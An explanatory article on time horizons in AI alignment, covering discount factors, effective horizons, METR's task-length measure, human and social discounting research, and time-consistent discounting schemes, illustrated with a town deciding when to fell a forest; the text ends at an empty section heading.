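# Time Horizons in AI Alignment: Human Values That Depend on the Long Term, and Whether a Planning Horizon Can Be Specified

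## What "time horizon" means for people and for AI systems

A time horizon is how far into the future a person or an AI system looks when making a decision, plan or judgment. A student revising for an exam may look weeks ahead, a couple saving for retirement decades, and a council planting oaks a century. AI systems have time horizons too, because a system that chooses between actions needs some way to compare outcomes that arrive at different times. Its developers may write the horizon into a formula, let the system learn it from human choices or ratings, or cap how far ahead it plans. Much of what people value takes years or generations to come about, but developers usually train an AI system by scoring minutes or hours of its activity. This mismatch makes time horizons a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

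Researchers use "time horizon" to mean different things. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) defines it as the future moment at which someone checks outcomes against an objective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it as a measure of how long a task an AI can finish. The same system could therefore have a horizon of centuries by the first definition and ten minutes by the second.

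### A forest, felled now or in thirty years

Suppose a town owns a forest and puts an AI system in charge of it. The system can fell the trees this year and sell the timber for €1 million. Or it can wait thirty years and sell the same stand for €2 million in today's money. (Leave aside the interest the town could earn meanwhile, and the walks, shade and clean water.) Whether waiting is right depends on the time horizon, and at least five things go by that name:

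- The *evaluation horizon* is how far ahead outcomes still count when someone judges the choice. If the town looks only at next year's accounts, felling wins, whatever the trees would have been worth later.
- The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the system looks when it chooses its own actions. A system that simulates ten years of growth never reaches the €2 million, even if the town would have counted it.
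- The *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training gives credit or blame for an action. If the developers trained the system in a simulator that reset every five years, no decision there ever earned anything for year thirty.
- The *discount function* is the weight, written d(t), that an outcome gets when it lies t steps ahead. Two towns may both count year thirty, one at nearly full weight and the other at a tenth.
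- *Task length* is how long a job the system can finish, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Drawing up a felling plan might take a forester a week. That week measures the difficulty of the job and has no bearing on how much the year 2056 matters.

The distinction between evaluation and planning horizons comes from *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015). In that paper, the evaluation horizon is part of the problem, so the planner can't change it. The planning horizon is a setting of the planning program and can differ from the evaluation horizon.

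### Learning from reward

Episodes and discount functions come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At each step the system, or *agent*, observes the *state* of its surroundings (the age of the trees, the price of timber) and takes an *action* (fell the trees, thin them or wait). It then receives a *reward*, which is a number, and the surroundings move to a new state. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

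The designer chooses how long rewards are added up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four arrangements. The task may last a fixed number of steps, like a thirty-year lease on the forest, or run until some final state, such as the last tree coming down. It may also go on for ever, in which case the designer either gives later rewards less weight or maximises the average reward per step.

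Developers of chat assistants use a variant in which the reward is based on people's judgments. Raters compare or score the assistant's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the predicted score serves as the reward. The episode is often a single answer or conversation. A rater who reads advice about a forest scores it within minutes, long before anyone can know how the forest turned out.

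### The discounted return

The rule that seems fairest, adding up all future reward at full weight, breaks down when the future has no end, because two very different policies can both have an infinite total. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a stranger example of failure, in which an agent can collect a single reward whenever it chooses. The reward grows slightly with every step the agent waits, approaching 1. If there is a last step, the agent waits until then and collects. With no last step, waiting one more step is always better, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. Hutter writes that "immortal agents are lazy." Someone deciding when to cut down a forest that gains a little value every year faces nearly the same problem.

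The standard remedy is to shrink the weight of a reward by a constant factor for each step of delay. This factor is the *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and the total is the *discounted return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward t steps ahead. The agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0 and gives distant rewards almost full weight when γ is near 1. The sum is finite if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

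The forest decision is an *intertemporal choice*, a choice between outcomes that differ in size and in delay. The system multiplies each outcome by its weight and chooses the larger product. If one step is a year, then at γ = 0.97 the weight on year thirty is 0.97^30, or about 0.40, so the later €2 million counts as €0.8 million and the system fells the forest now. At γ = 0.99 the weight is about 0.74, so the later sale counts as €1.48 million and the system waits. The two options are equal at a γ of roughly 0.977. Over longer periods the weights become tiny. At γ = 0.95 the weight on year one hundred is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so a benefit of €1 million a century from now counts for about €6,000 today.

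The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). Engineers call this number the *effective horizon*, because an endless future weighted this way counts as much as that many steps at full weight. At γ = 0.97 it is about 33 steps, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100. Jiang and colleagues point out that some planning programs use this formula to set how many steps they search ahead.

It is a soft edge, though. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight still lies beyond step 100. Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. Hutter takes the point by which half the weight has gone by. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader pick the share ε to ignore, and the horizon is then the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. The choice of definition makes a large difference:

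| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight at step 30 | Weight at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 | 0.21 | 0.006 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 23 | 152 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

An effective horizon also moves forward with time. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, uses separate notation for an agent's age and its look-ahead. The distinction matters in the forest example because a manager with γ = 0.97 looks about 33 years ahead this year and will still do so in 2050, whereas a manager with a fixed deadline in 2056 has 30 years left now and will have six in 2050.

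No value of γ suits every task. An effective horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess, and Hutter observes that for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Raising γ also doesn't change behaviour steadily in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². This return is close to zero when γ is near 0 or near 1, so the agent goes left at both extremes and right in between. A similar case is a logging road that earns money next year and causes a landslide the year after. A very short-sighted manager would reject the road because the money is too far off, and a far-sighted one would reject it because of the landslide, but a manager with a horizon in between would build it.

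The same γ can also stand for different attitudes. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that discounting fits a process that has a 1−γ chance of ending at every step, such as the operation of a robot that may break down. If fire has a 3% chance of destroying the forest in any year, the trees have a 0.97^30, or about 40%, chance of surviving to year thirty. A town that cares about its grandchildren as much as itself, but fears fire, would then use the same γ of 0.97 as a town that doesn't fear fire but cares less about later people.

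### How long is a step?

A discount factor sets an agent's planning horizon in steps, so the horizon's length in real time depends on how long each step lasts. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is under two minutes if a step lasts a second, a little over three months if it lasts a day, and a century if it lasts a year.

For AI agents that work on computers, a step is often one action, such as running a command or sending a message, and actions take varying amounts of time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one run of 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about 13 seconds each. Only two of the actions changed anything in the outside world: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. An effective horizon of 100 steps would cover that whole run but give little weight to whatever the message led to the next day. Repeated failures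 can also turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so 100 steps cover less of a job when an agent makes more mistakes.

Suppose the forest manager acted at that pace, about once every 13 seconds, and the town still wanted year thirty to weigh 0.40. The discount factor per action would have to be about 0.999999987. Rounding it to 1 would remove the discount, and rounding it to 0.9999 would shorten the effective horizon to about a day and a half.

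### The curve that fits people better

With a constant γ, the discount function is *exponential*: d(t) = γ^t. Every further year of delay takes off the same percentage. Researchers usually model people with a *hyperbolic* function instead, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues note:

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + kt}$$

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 0.05 per year, an outcome thirty years away has a weight of 0.40, the same as under an exponential with γ = 0.97, so two managers using these curves would make the same decision about the forest. The curves differ at nearly every other delay. The hyperbolic manager takes almost 5% off for the first year of delay and less than 1% for the hundredth, while the exponential manager takes off 3% every year. A benefit a century away keeps a weight of 0.17 on the hyperbolic curve and 0.05 on the exponential one.

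The hyperbolic weights also sum to infinity over an endless future, so the curve has no equivalent of 1/(1−γ), and getting a finite horizon from it requires a cut-off. A manager who discounts hyperbolically may drop a plan as its date approaches, which a constant γ prevents.

### How long a job an AI can finish

The task-length sense of "time horizon" has a separate origin in the testing of AI abilities. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each task typically had about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then has AI agents try the same tasks and fits a curve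 relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) lists common misreadings of this figure. The figure measures how much continuous human labour an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. For one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. It varies widely by field. METR estimates a related model's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

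The length of task that AI systems can finish has since grown quickly. METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to an account of it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no answer to check. Deciding when to fell a forest is closer to that kind of work. But even a perfect score would show only that a system could carry out a long job, not how much weight it gave to what happened afterwards.

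### One system, several horizons

Suppose a client of thirty-five asks an AI adviser how much to put into a pension. To advise well, the adviser has to consider the client's next thirty years, so its evaluation horizon is thirty years. It makes no plans of its own beyond the conversation, so its planning horizon is a few minutes. In training, the episode may have been one answer and one rating. The discount function is the weight the advice gives to the client's sixties relative to their forties. The task length is the time a human adviser would need for the same work, which might be an hour. Whether this system counts as "long-term" or "short-term" therefore depends on which of these measures is meant.

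The forest manager's time horizons can also differ. The town may judge results over fifty years while the system plans only ten years ahead. When the system's forecasts rest on little data, the shorter plan can even turn out better by the town's fifty-year standard. Training the system in five-year episodes also does not guarantee that it will be indifferent to year six.

The town has three questions to settle. Which horizon does it want, given that its residents may disagree and some of the people affected are not yet born? Can anyone write that horizon down, or have the system learn it from what people choose and how they rate its work? Once the system is trained and running the forest, how could the town check that the system has that horizon?

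## Why human values reach over long periods, and how people weigh the future

The town with the forest has to decide which horizon it wants. It could ask residents what they care about or watch how they choose, and the two methods may give very different answers. People spend decades on a marriage or a craft, and plant trees whose shade they will never use. Yet the same people may choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

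### Values that need years

A long friendship consists of years of shared jokes, favours and quarrels. Learning a skill and raising a child also take years, and much of the effort comes before the reward. A beginner on the violin may sound awful for two years, and someone who judged the lessons week by week, without considering the later playing, would advise giving up.

People also care about what happens after they die. In 1834 the economist John Rae named the wish to leave something to others as one of two main forces behind saving (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, 2002). In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if people knew an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their own deaths, many would lose heart in much of what they now do, such as searching for a cure for cancer, even though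 they would die no sooner. If he is right, a shorter future for humanity would also make present activities less worthwhile. A discount function doesn't capture this effect, because it only sets how much later outcomes count.

The worth of some events also depends on what comes before and after them. The philosopher David Velleman defends this view in *Well-Being and Time* by comparing two lives with equal amounts of momentary well-being. One begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into misery. Velleman thinks most people would call the rising life better, but if a life were worth the sum of its moments, the two would be equally good. On that view, the opening chapters of a biography would also limit how well the subject's life could turn out, which is not how people read biographies.

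Velleman doubts that people simply give more weight to whatever comes late. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success, in either their thirties or their fifties, would have no strong preference, but would care whether the success came after a long climb or just before a fall. In his clearest example, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce and a happy second marriage in one life, and lead to happiness with the same partner in another. Both lives are equally good from day to day, but only the person who stayed married can look back on the bad years as the foundation of the good ones.

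Other philosophers reject this. *A new well-being atomism* argues that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments. A book chapter with the same title as Velleman's essay, *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. On that view, the reconciled spouse is better off only if having come through the bad years makes the later days happier.

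The dispute matters for the discounted return because that return is a weighted sum of moments. Suppose one life has five decades with well-being of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another has the same decades in reverse. At γ = 0.97 per year, weighting each decade from its first year, the rising life scores about 7.2 and the declining life about 10.7. The declining life scores higher for any γ between 0 and 1, whereas Velleman expects most people to judge the rising life better. If the days in the two marriages match one for one, every discount function gives the marriages equal scores. A designer could make the reward depend on the whole history, but would then have to specify which histories are good.

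Survey answers suggest that the order of events matters to ordinary people too. In one study that Frederick and colleagues describe, Gretchen Chapman asked people about imaginary sequences of headaches with the same total pain. Between 82% and 92% preferred the pain to lessen over time, whether the sequence lasted an hour or twenty years. In another study, most people wanted to eat at a fine French restaurant in one month rather than two. A second group was offered both the French dinner and a meal at home, one in each month, and most put the French dinner last. Most people in the first group would probably have eaten at home in the other month anyway, so the wording alone made the second group more willing to wait.

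### The $100 and the $110

Most research on discounting uses sums of money and fairly short delays. Its best-known finding is the *preference reversal*. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, although both choices offer $10 more for waiting one more day. Frederick and colleagues give this illustration and cite experiments that found such reversals in people and pigeons.

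Exponential discounting can't produce this pattern, because delaying both payments by thirty days multiplies both values by γ^30 and leaves their order unchanged. Under hyperbolic discounting with a steep k of 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, so a person prefers $100 today. With both payments delayed by thirty days, the $100 is worth about $14.30 and the $110 about $15.30, so the person prefers the larger payment.

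Participants in the experiments answered questions about both pairs of payments in the same session. Researchers usually assume that a person who now prefers the later $110 would switch to the $100 once the thirty days had passed, but testing this would require a second session at that point.

Measured discount rates also fall as the delay grows. In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money received in a month, a year or ten years would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

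It is less clear that such answers follow a smooth hyperbolic curve. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates from many studies, the decline in discount rates over longer horizons disappeared once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discounted a two-year period more in total when it was split into three eight-month periods than when it was treated as a whole, while their rates for the three periods were about equal. Some of the apparent curve may therefore come from how finely a question divides time.

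The rates also depend on how much is at stake and how the experimenter describes the choice. Thaler's respondents treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, but $3,000 now as equal to only $4,000 in a year. In another study, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to get it at once, while people who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year. Across the studies in the review, estimated annual rates ran from −6% to infinity, and the range did not narrow as methods developed.

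Choices about money reflect more than *pure time preference*, which means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later. People may also prefer money sooner because they doubt that the experimenter will pay later, or because they expect to be richer next year. Anyone who can save and borrow freely at the same interest rate should take whichever sum is worth more at that rate, however patient they are.

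### Sixty-one countries

How much people discount the future varies more between individuals than between countries, even very different ones. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues surveyed 13,629 people for *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), in 61 countries that hold about three-quarters of the world's population. Participants first chose between about a tenth of their country's average monthly household income now and 10% more in a year. For Americans, this meant $500 now or $550 in a year. If they took the money now, the later offer rose to $600 and then $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Further questions covered paying money instead of receiving it, larger sums, and delays that started in the future. All the choices were hypothetical.

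The researchers scored each person from 0 (always chose later gains and earlier payments) to 19 (always chose earlier gains and later payments). The average was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in scores.

The researchers also counted five patterns that a constant discount rate doesn't allow, including the preference reversal. About 54% of participants showed at least one, and the patterns appeared in every country. The most common, at 40%, was discounting gains more than losses. For example, a person takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but also prefers to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year. Because nearly half the participants showed none of the patterns, a developer who built the hyperbolic curve into a model of "the human" would misdescribe many people.

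People discounted the future more heavily in countries with high inflation or high inequality. Ruggeri and colleagues consider it rational to prefer money now in such conditions, since inflation reduces what the money will buy later. An AI system that saw only people's choices could wrongly infer that someone living with hyperinflation doesn't care about the future.

### A discount rate for society

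Governments need a discount rate too, because the costs of a railway, a dam or a cut in carbon emissions come decades before many of the benefits. Economists often start from the *Ramsey rule*, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here r is the *social discount rate*, the percentage by which the value of a benefit falls for each year of delay. The first term, δ (delta), is the rate of pure time preference. The second term, ηg, accounts for later people being richer, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra euro falls as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit of another euro. A society that gave every generation equal weight would have a δ of zero, but would still discount a later euro if it expected growth.

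The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3% a year, r is 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus wanted a rate closer to the returns people earn on investments. His long-term rate was 4.5%, which fits a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 1.5%.

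Over a century, the gap of 3.1 percentage points between the two discount rates produces a roughly twentyfold difference in how much future harm counts. Harm in a hundred years has about 0.25 of its present weight at Stern's rate of 1.4%, and about 0.012 at Nordhaus's rate of 4.5%. Preventing €1 million of damage in a hundred years would therefore be worth up to €250,000 today by Stern's figures, but only about €12,000 by Nordhaus's. Disagreement about pure time preference (δ) accounts for less than half of the gap in rates. Raising Stern's δ alone to 1.5% would give a discount rate of 2.8% and a weight of about 0.06.

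Most specialists fall between these positions. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2014 survey of economists who had published on discounting, 185 of whom gave numbers. The median recommended discount rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters found acceptable, and recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%. For the rate of pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%. Drupp and colleagues therefore reject the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero.

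About 92% of the respondents said they would be comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. Within that range, the weight given to a benefit a century away varies sevenfold, from 0.37 at 1% to 0.05 at 3%. Many respondents didn't get their recommended rate from the Ramsey rule. Putting each economist's own values for δ, η and g into the formula gives an average of about 3.5%, well above the average recommendation of 2.3%. In their comments, respondents justified departing from the rule by citing, for example, uncertainty about growth and the growing scarcity of natural goods that money can't replace.

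### Is it wrong to count later people for less?

The case against pure time preference starts from impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in any year, so the date alone can't be a reason to count it for less. Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and many later writers took this impartiality as basic, according to the philosopher Hilary Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change*.

Greaves also argues from the case of a woman named Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and everyone else would be equally well off either way. It seems plainly better for her to live later, but a positive δ can make that outcome count as worse because it gives less weight to all of her well-being if she lives later.

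Discounting also gives odd results for the past. If the same formula is extended to the past, a death in 1800 was worse than the same death today. If it applies only to the future, a person's judgments change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts his future pleasure by 60% a day but counts past and present pleasure equally. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. On Wednesday he thinks the two would have been better, a regret he could have foreseen on Monday.

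A common reply is that impartiality would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would require them to save more than two-thirds of their income for people who will probably be richer. According to a post by the Cato Institute (2006), an American think tank, Partha Dasgupta found that the present generation should save 97.5% of national income in a simple model with Stern's δ of 0.1% and a 4% return on investment. Under the Ramsey rule with η at 1, the best growth rate in this model is 4 − 0.1 = 3.9% a year. Wealth that earns 4% can grow that fast only if people reinvest 97.5% of the earnings.

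But these figures may be a reason to change the other numbers in the model instead. With δ still at 0.1%, raising η to 2 in the same calculation lowers the saving rate to about 49%, and raising η to 3 lowers it to about 33%. Dasgupta himself blamed the low η. Assuming more technical progress can also lower the required saving. Arrow's argument therefore doesn't establish that later people matter less.

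Another reply is that people may justifiably care more about those close to them. On this view, just as parents may put their children before strangers, the present generation may favour itself and its near descendants. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, trace this tradition to David Hume. They think it probably matches public attitudes around the world, and they criticise the Stern Review for leaving it out.

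Critics answer that permission to favour your own children doesn't make other people's welfare less valuable. Special concern also fits poorly with a constant annual discount. Someone may care more about a great-grandchild than about a stranger alive today, and has no closer tie to a stranger born in 2150 than to one born in 2250.

Derek Parfit and Tyler Cowen argued against discounting the welfare of later generations. But for choices within one life, Frederick and colleagues credit Parfit with the most compelling defence of caring less about the future. Fewer of a person's present hopes, loves and ideals will survive in a more distant self, so, he argued, it can't be irrational to care less about that self. This argument may not explain how people actually discount. Shane Frederick asked people how similar they were to themselves five years earlier and would be five years later, and found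 no link between their answers and their discount rates for money.

Some economists would base the discount rate on how people save rather than on their own ethical judgment. One objection is that how people treat their own later years doesn't settle how a government should treat people who aren't yet born. The same objection applies to an AI developer who measures how people discount their own money and then uses that rate to weigh harm to others a century from now.

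### Which choice counts?

Suppose the town asked for "the" human discount rate for its forest, which it could fell now for €1 million or in thirty years for €2 million. The candidates already described would lead to different decisions:

| Source of the rate | Annual rate | Weight at year 30 | Weight at year 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler's ten-year answers | 19% | 0.003 | almost 0 | fell now |
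| Nordhaus | 4.5% | 0.27 | 0.012 | fell now |
| Median expert in Drupp and colleagues | 2% | 0.55 | 0.14 | wait |
| Stern | 1.4% | 0.66 | 0.25 | wait |

Thaler's figure describes how people answered questions about small sums of money for themselves, while the others are recommendations for whole societies. Deciding which question matters would remove some of the disagreement, but even one person can have conflicting preferences about a single decision.

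*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership is worth −1 point, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 point at the start, so the person joins. When they reach the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Their choices show that they want to be fit but don't want to exercise. Since only exponential discounting rules out such switches, Skalse and Abate note that for people like this there is no single clear sense in which a course of action is "better".

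People often side with their plans against their impulses. Someone may pour vodka down the drain to avoid drinking it the next day, but people rarely hide a bottle to make sure they will drink. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, executives taking a course at MIT could set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. Many chose earlier dates even though they could have made all three papers due at the end of term.

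However, an AI system can't treat every departure from a constant discount rate as a mistake. Frederick and colleagues point out that people who depart from one usually don't think they have made a mistake, even after someone explains the pattern to them. In one study, people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. They kept that preference after the researchers told them that they could spend more every year if they took the falling salary and saved some of it. They may have doubted that they would save, or disliked a falling wage. An AI system that corrected their choice would be overruling a judgment they had already reconsidered.

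Waiting for the later self to decide doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose someone in the fifth year of the troubled marriage in Velleman's example asks an AI adviser whether to leave. If they rate the advice that evening, they may favor whichever answer brings relief. Ten years later, they might be glad they stayed, or happily remarried and glad they left. The adviser can't use that later judgment as a neutral test, because its advice may help determine which of these later selves does the judging.

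## Writing a horizon into a mathematical objective

Suppose the town has decided whose judgment about the forest counts. Its developers must now turn that judgment into a formula that gives every future year a weight. They can choose from several, and some that look almost alike lead to very different behaviour.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, put most of the options into one notation. They write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward arriving at time t. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total:

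$$V_k = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d_t^k \, r_t$$

A scheme is *sliding* if the weight it gives a reward depends only on the delay, t − k. A reward ten years away then has the same weight whether the present year is 2030 or 2080. In other schemes, each date has a fixed weight that doesn't change as the date approaches.

| Scheme | Weight at time k on a reward at time t | What the designer has to choose |
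|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | 1 before date m, 0 from then on | m |
| Sliding window | 1 for H steps, counting the present one, then 0 | H |
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | γ |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | κ, the steepness |
| Horizon that grows with age | for example 1/(t(t+1)) | the curve, and when the clock starts |
| Average reward | the same for every step | no number |
| No discounting | 1 | no number, but the rewards must die away |

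### An end date or a moving window

With a fixed end date, every reward before date m counts in full and later ones count for nothing. This suits an agent whose working life ends at m. But in the last year of a thirty-year lease, a forest manager with this objective would cut down every tree, even a sapling, whose timber covered the cost of felling it. The town could prevent this by paying for the trees left standing, but whoever set the price would have to decide how much the years after the lease matter. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, adds that people seldom know m in advance, because how long they keep an agent running depends on how well it works.

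A sliding window has no last year, because its end moves forward with the agent. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work this way. But Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a two-step window never collects a reward. The agent can collect only once, and the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. At step 1 the agent can see the 1/2 and the 2/3, so it waits, intending to collect at step 2. At step 2 it can see the 2/3 and the 3/4, so it waits again, and it does the same at every later step.

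The immortal agent described earlier waited forever for a growing reward because it gave full weight to an endless future. The agent with the window also waits forever, even though it looks only two steps ahead, because at every step it plans to collect on the next one. An agent with exponential discounting eventually collects. At γ = 0.9, the rewards at steps 1 to 4, discounted to the start, are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, so the agent plans to collect at step 3 and does so. At γ = 0.999, it collects at step 31.

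Lattimore and Hutter note that this problem seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards that grow like this. The rewards from a forest do grow this way, at least while the trees are young.

### When an agent keeps to its plans

The agent with the window learns nothing new between steps, so it changes its plan only because time has passed. An agent is *time consistent* if it never does this, whatever its surroundings. Such an agent can still react to a fire or a fall in timber prices, because its plan can already include what to do in those events.

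Lattimore and Hutter proved exactly which weights have this property. An agent is time consistent if and only if its weights at every later time k are a rescaled copy of its first ones:

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k \, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

Here α_k is a single number for each k, the same for all dates t.

Rescaling is enough, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every plan's total by that number, so the same plan is still best.

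To stay consistent, an agent can change its weights on future dates only by multiplying them all by the same factor. Suppose it first gives year 10 a weight of 0.8 and year 20 a weight of 0.4, but by year 5 the ratio between them has changed from 2:1 to 3:1. At the start, it prefers €2.1 million in year 20 to €1 million in year 10, by 0.84 to 0.80. In year 5 it prefers the earlier sum, because year 10 now has three times the weight of year 20 and the later sum is only 2.1 times as large. Any change in the ratio between any two dates would allow a similar reversal, so a consistent agent must keep all the ratios fixed, which is possible only if every weight changes by the same factor.

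The economist Robert Strotz had concluded in 1955 that a sliding scheme is time consistent only if it discounts exponentially. This narrower result follows from the theorem. Let Dₙ be the weight a sliding scheme puts on a reward n steps away. When one step passes, a reward that was n + 1 steps away is n steps away, so its weight changes from D₍ₙ₊₁₎ to Dₙ. By the theorem, the scheme is time consistent only if this change multiplies every weight by the same number α. So D₁ = D₀/α, and in general Dₙ = D₀/αⁿ. Writing γ for 1/α gives Dₙ = D₀γⁿ, which is exponential discounting, or no discounting in the limiting case γ = 1.

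Hyperbolic weights fail this test, which is why they allow the preference reversals described earlier. With κ = 0.05 per year, a forest manager initially gives year 10 about 1.33 times the weight of year 20, but 1.5 times the weight once year 10 arrives. Raising the denominator to a power above 1 gives the weights a finite sum but doesn't make them consistent.

### How much damage inconsistency does

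Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's loss, judged by its initial weights, is at most a sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding γ to a few decimal places is therefore safe if the weights barely change, and cutting off an exponential curve after a fixed number of steps is safe if little weight lies beyond the cutoff. The two-step window does so much damage because it cuts off at a point where the weight is still 1.

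An agent that knows its weights will change can also plan around its later choices. In another of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose between two options at the next step: 3 at once, or 1 at once and 3 a step later. Its present weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so these plans are worth 8, 5 and 9, and the last plan is best. But at the second step it will weigh that step at 3 and the third at 1, so taking 3 at once will be worth 9 and waiting only 6. If the agent foresees that it won't wait, it takes the 4 now.

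Foresight doesn't always determine what an agent should do. In the postponement example, an agent should wait if it expects to collect at the next step, and collect now otherwise. Collecting at every odd step and collecting at every even step are therefore both patterns that no later self has reason to break. The odd pattern yields 1/2 at step 1, and the even pattern yields 2/3 at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as one more reason to use consistent weights.

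### A horizon that grows with age

Exponential discounting is the only consistent choice among sliding schemes, but a designer can also attach weights to dates. Any list of weights is then consistent, as long as the agent keeps the same list all its life. Hutter recommends weights that fall roughly as the inverse square of the date, such as 1/(t(t+1)). From step k onwards these add up to 1/k, and from step 2k onwards to half that. Half of the remaining weight therefore lies within the next k steps, so an agent of age k has an effective horizon of k. Hutter thinks people are somewhat similar, since someone aged k seldom plans for more than the next k years.

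Suppose a manager with these weights can sell the timber for €1 million now or for €2 million thirty years later. In year 30 of its working life, it values the later sale at only about €0.5 million and fells the trees. In year 100, it values the same offer at about €1.19 million and waits. It first prefers to wait in year 72. The manager is still consistent, because at any age up to 100 it gives year 130 about 0.59 times the weight of year 100. It grows more patient because the weights fall by a smaller proportion over a thirty-year wait that starts later.

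This approach has a weakness, because the horizon depends on where the clock starts. If the developers replace the manager with a new version every five years and start each version's clock at 1, the forest will always have a young manager with a short horizon. They could start the clock at 100 instead, but that means choosing a horizon of a century. The developers also have to choose how steeply the weights fall. By Hutter's formula, weights proportional to t^−1.5 give an effective horizon of about three times the agent's age, and weights proportional to t^−3 give about 0.4 times its age.

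### Averages and undiscounted totals

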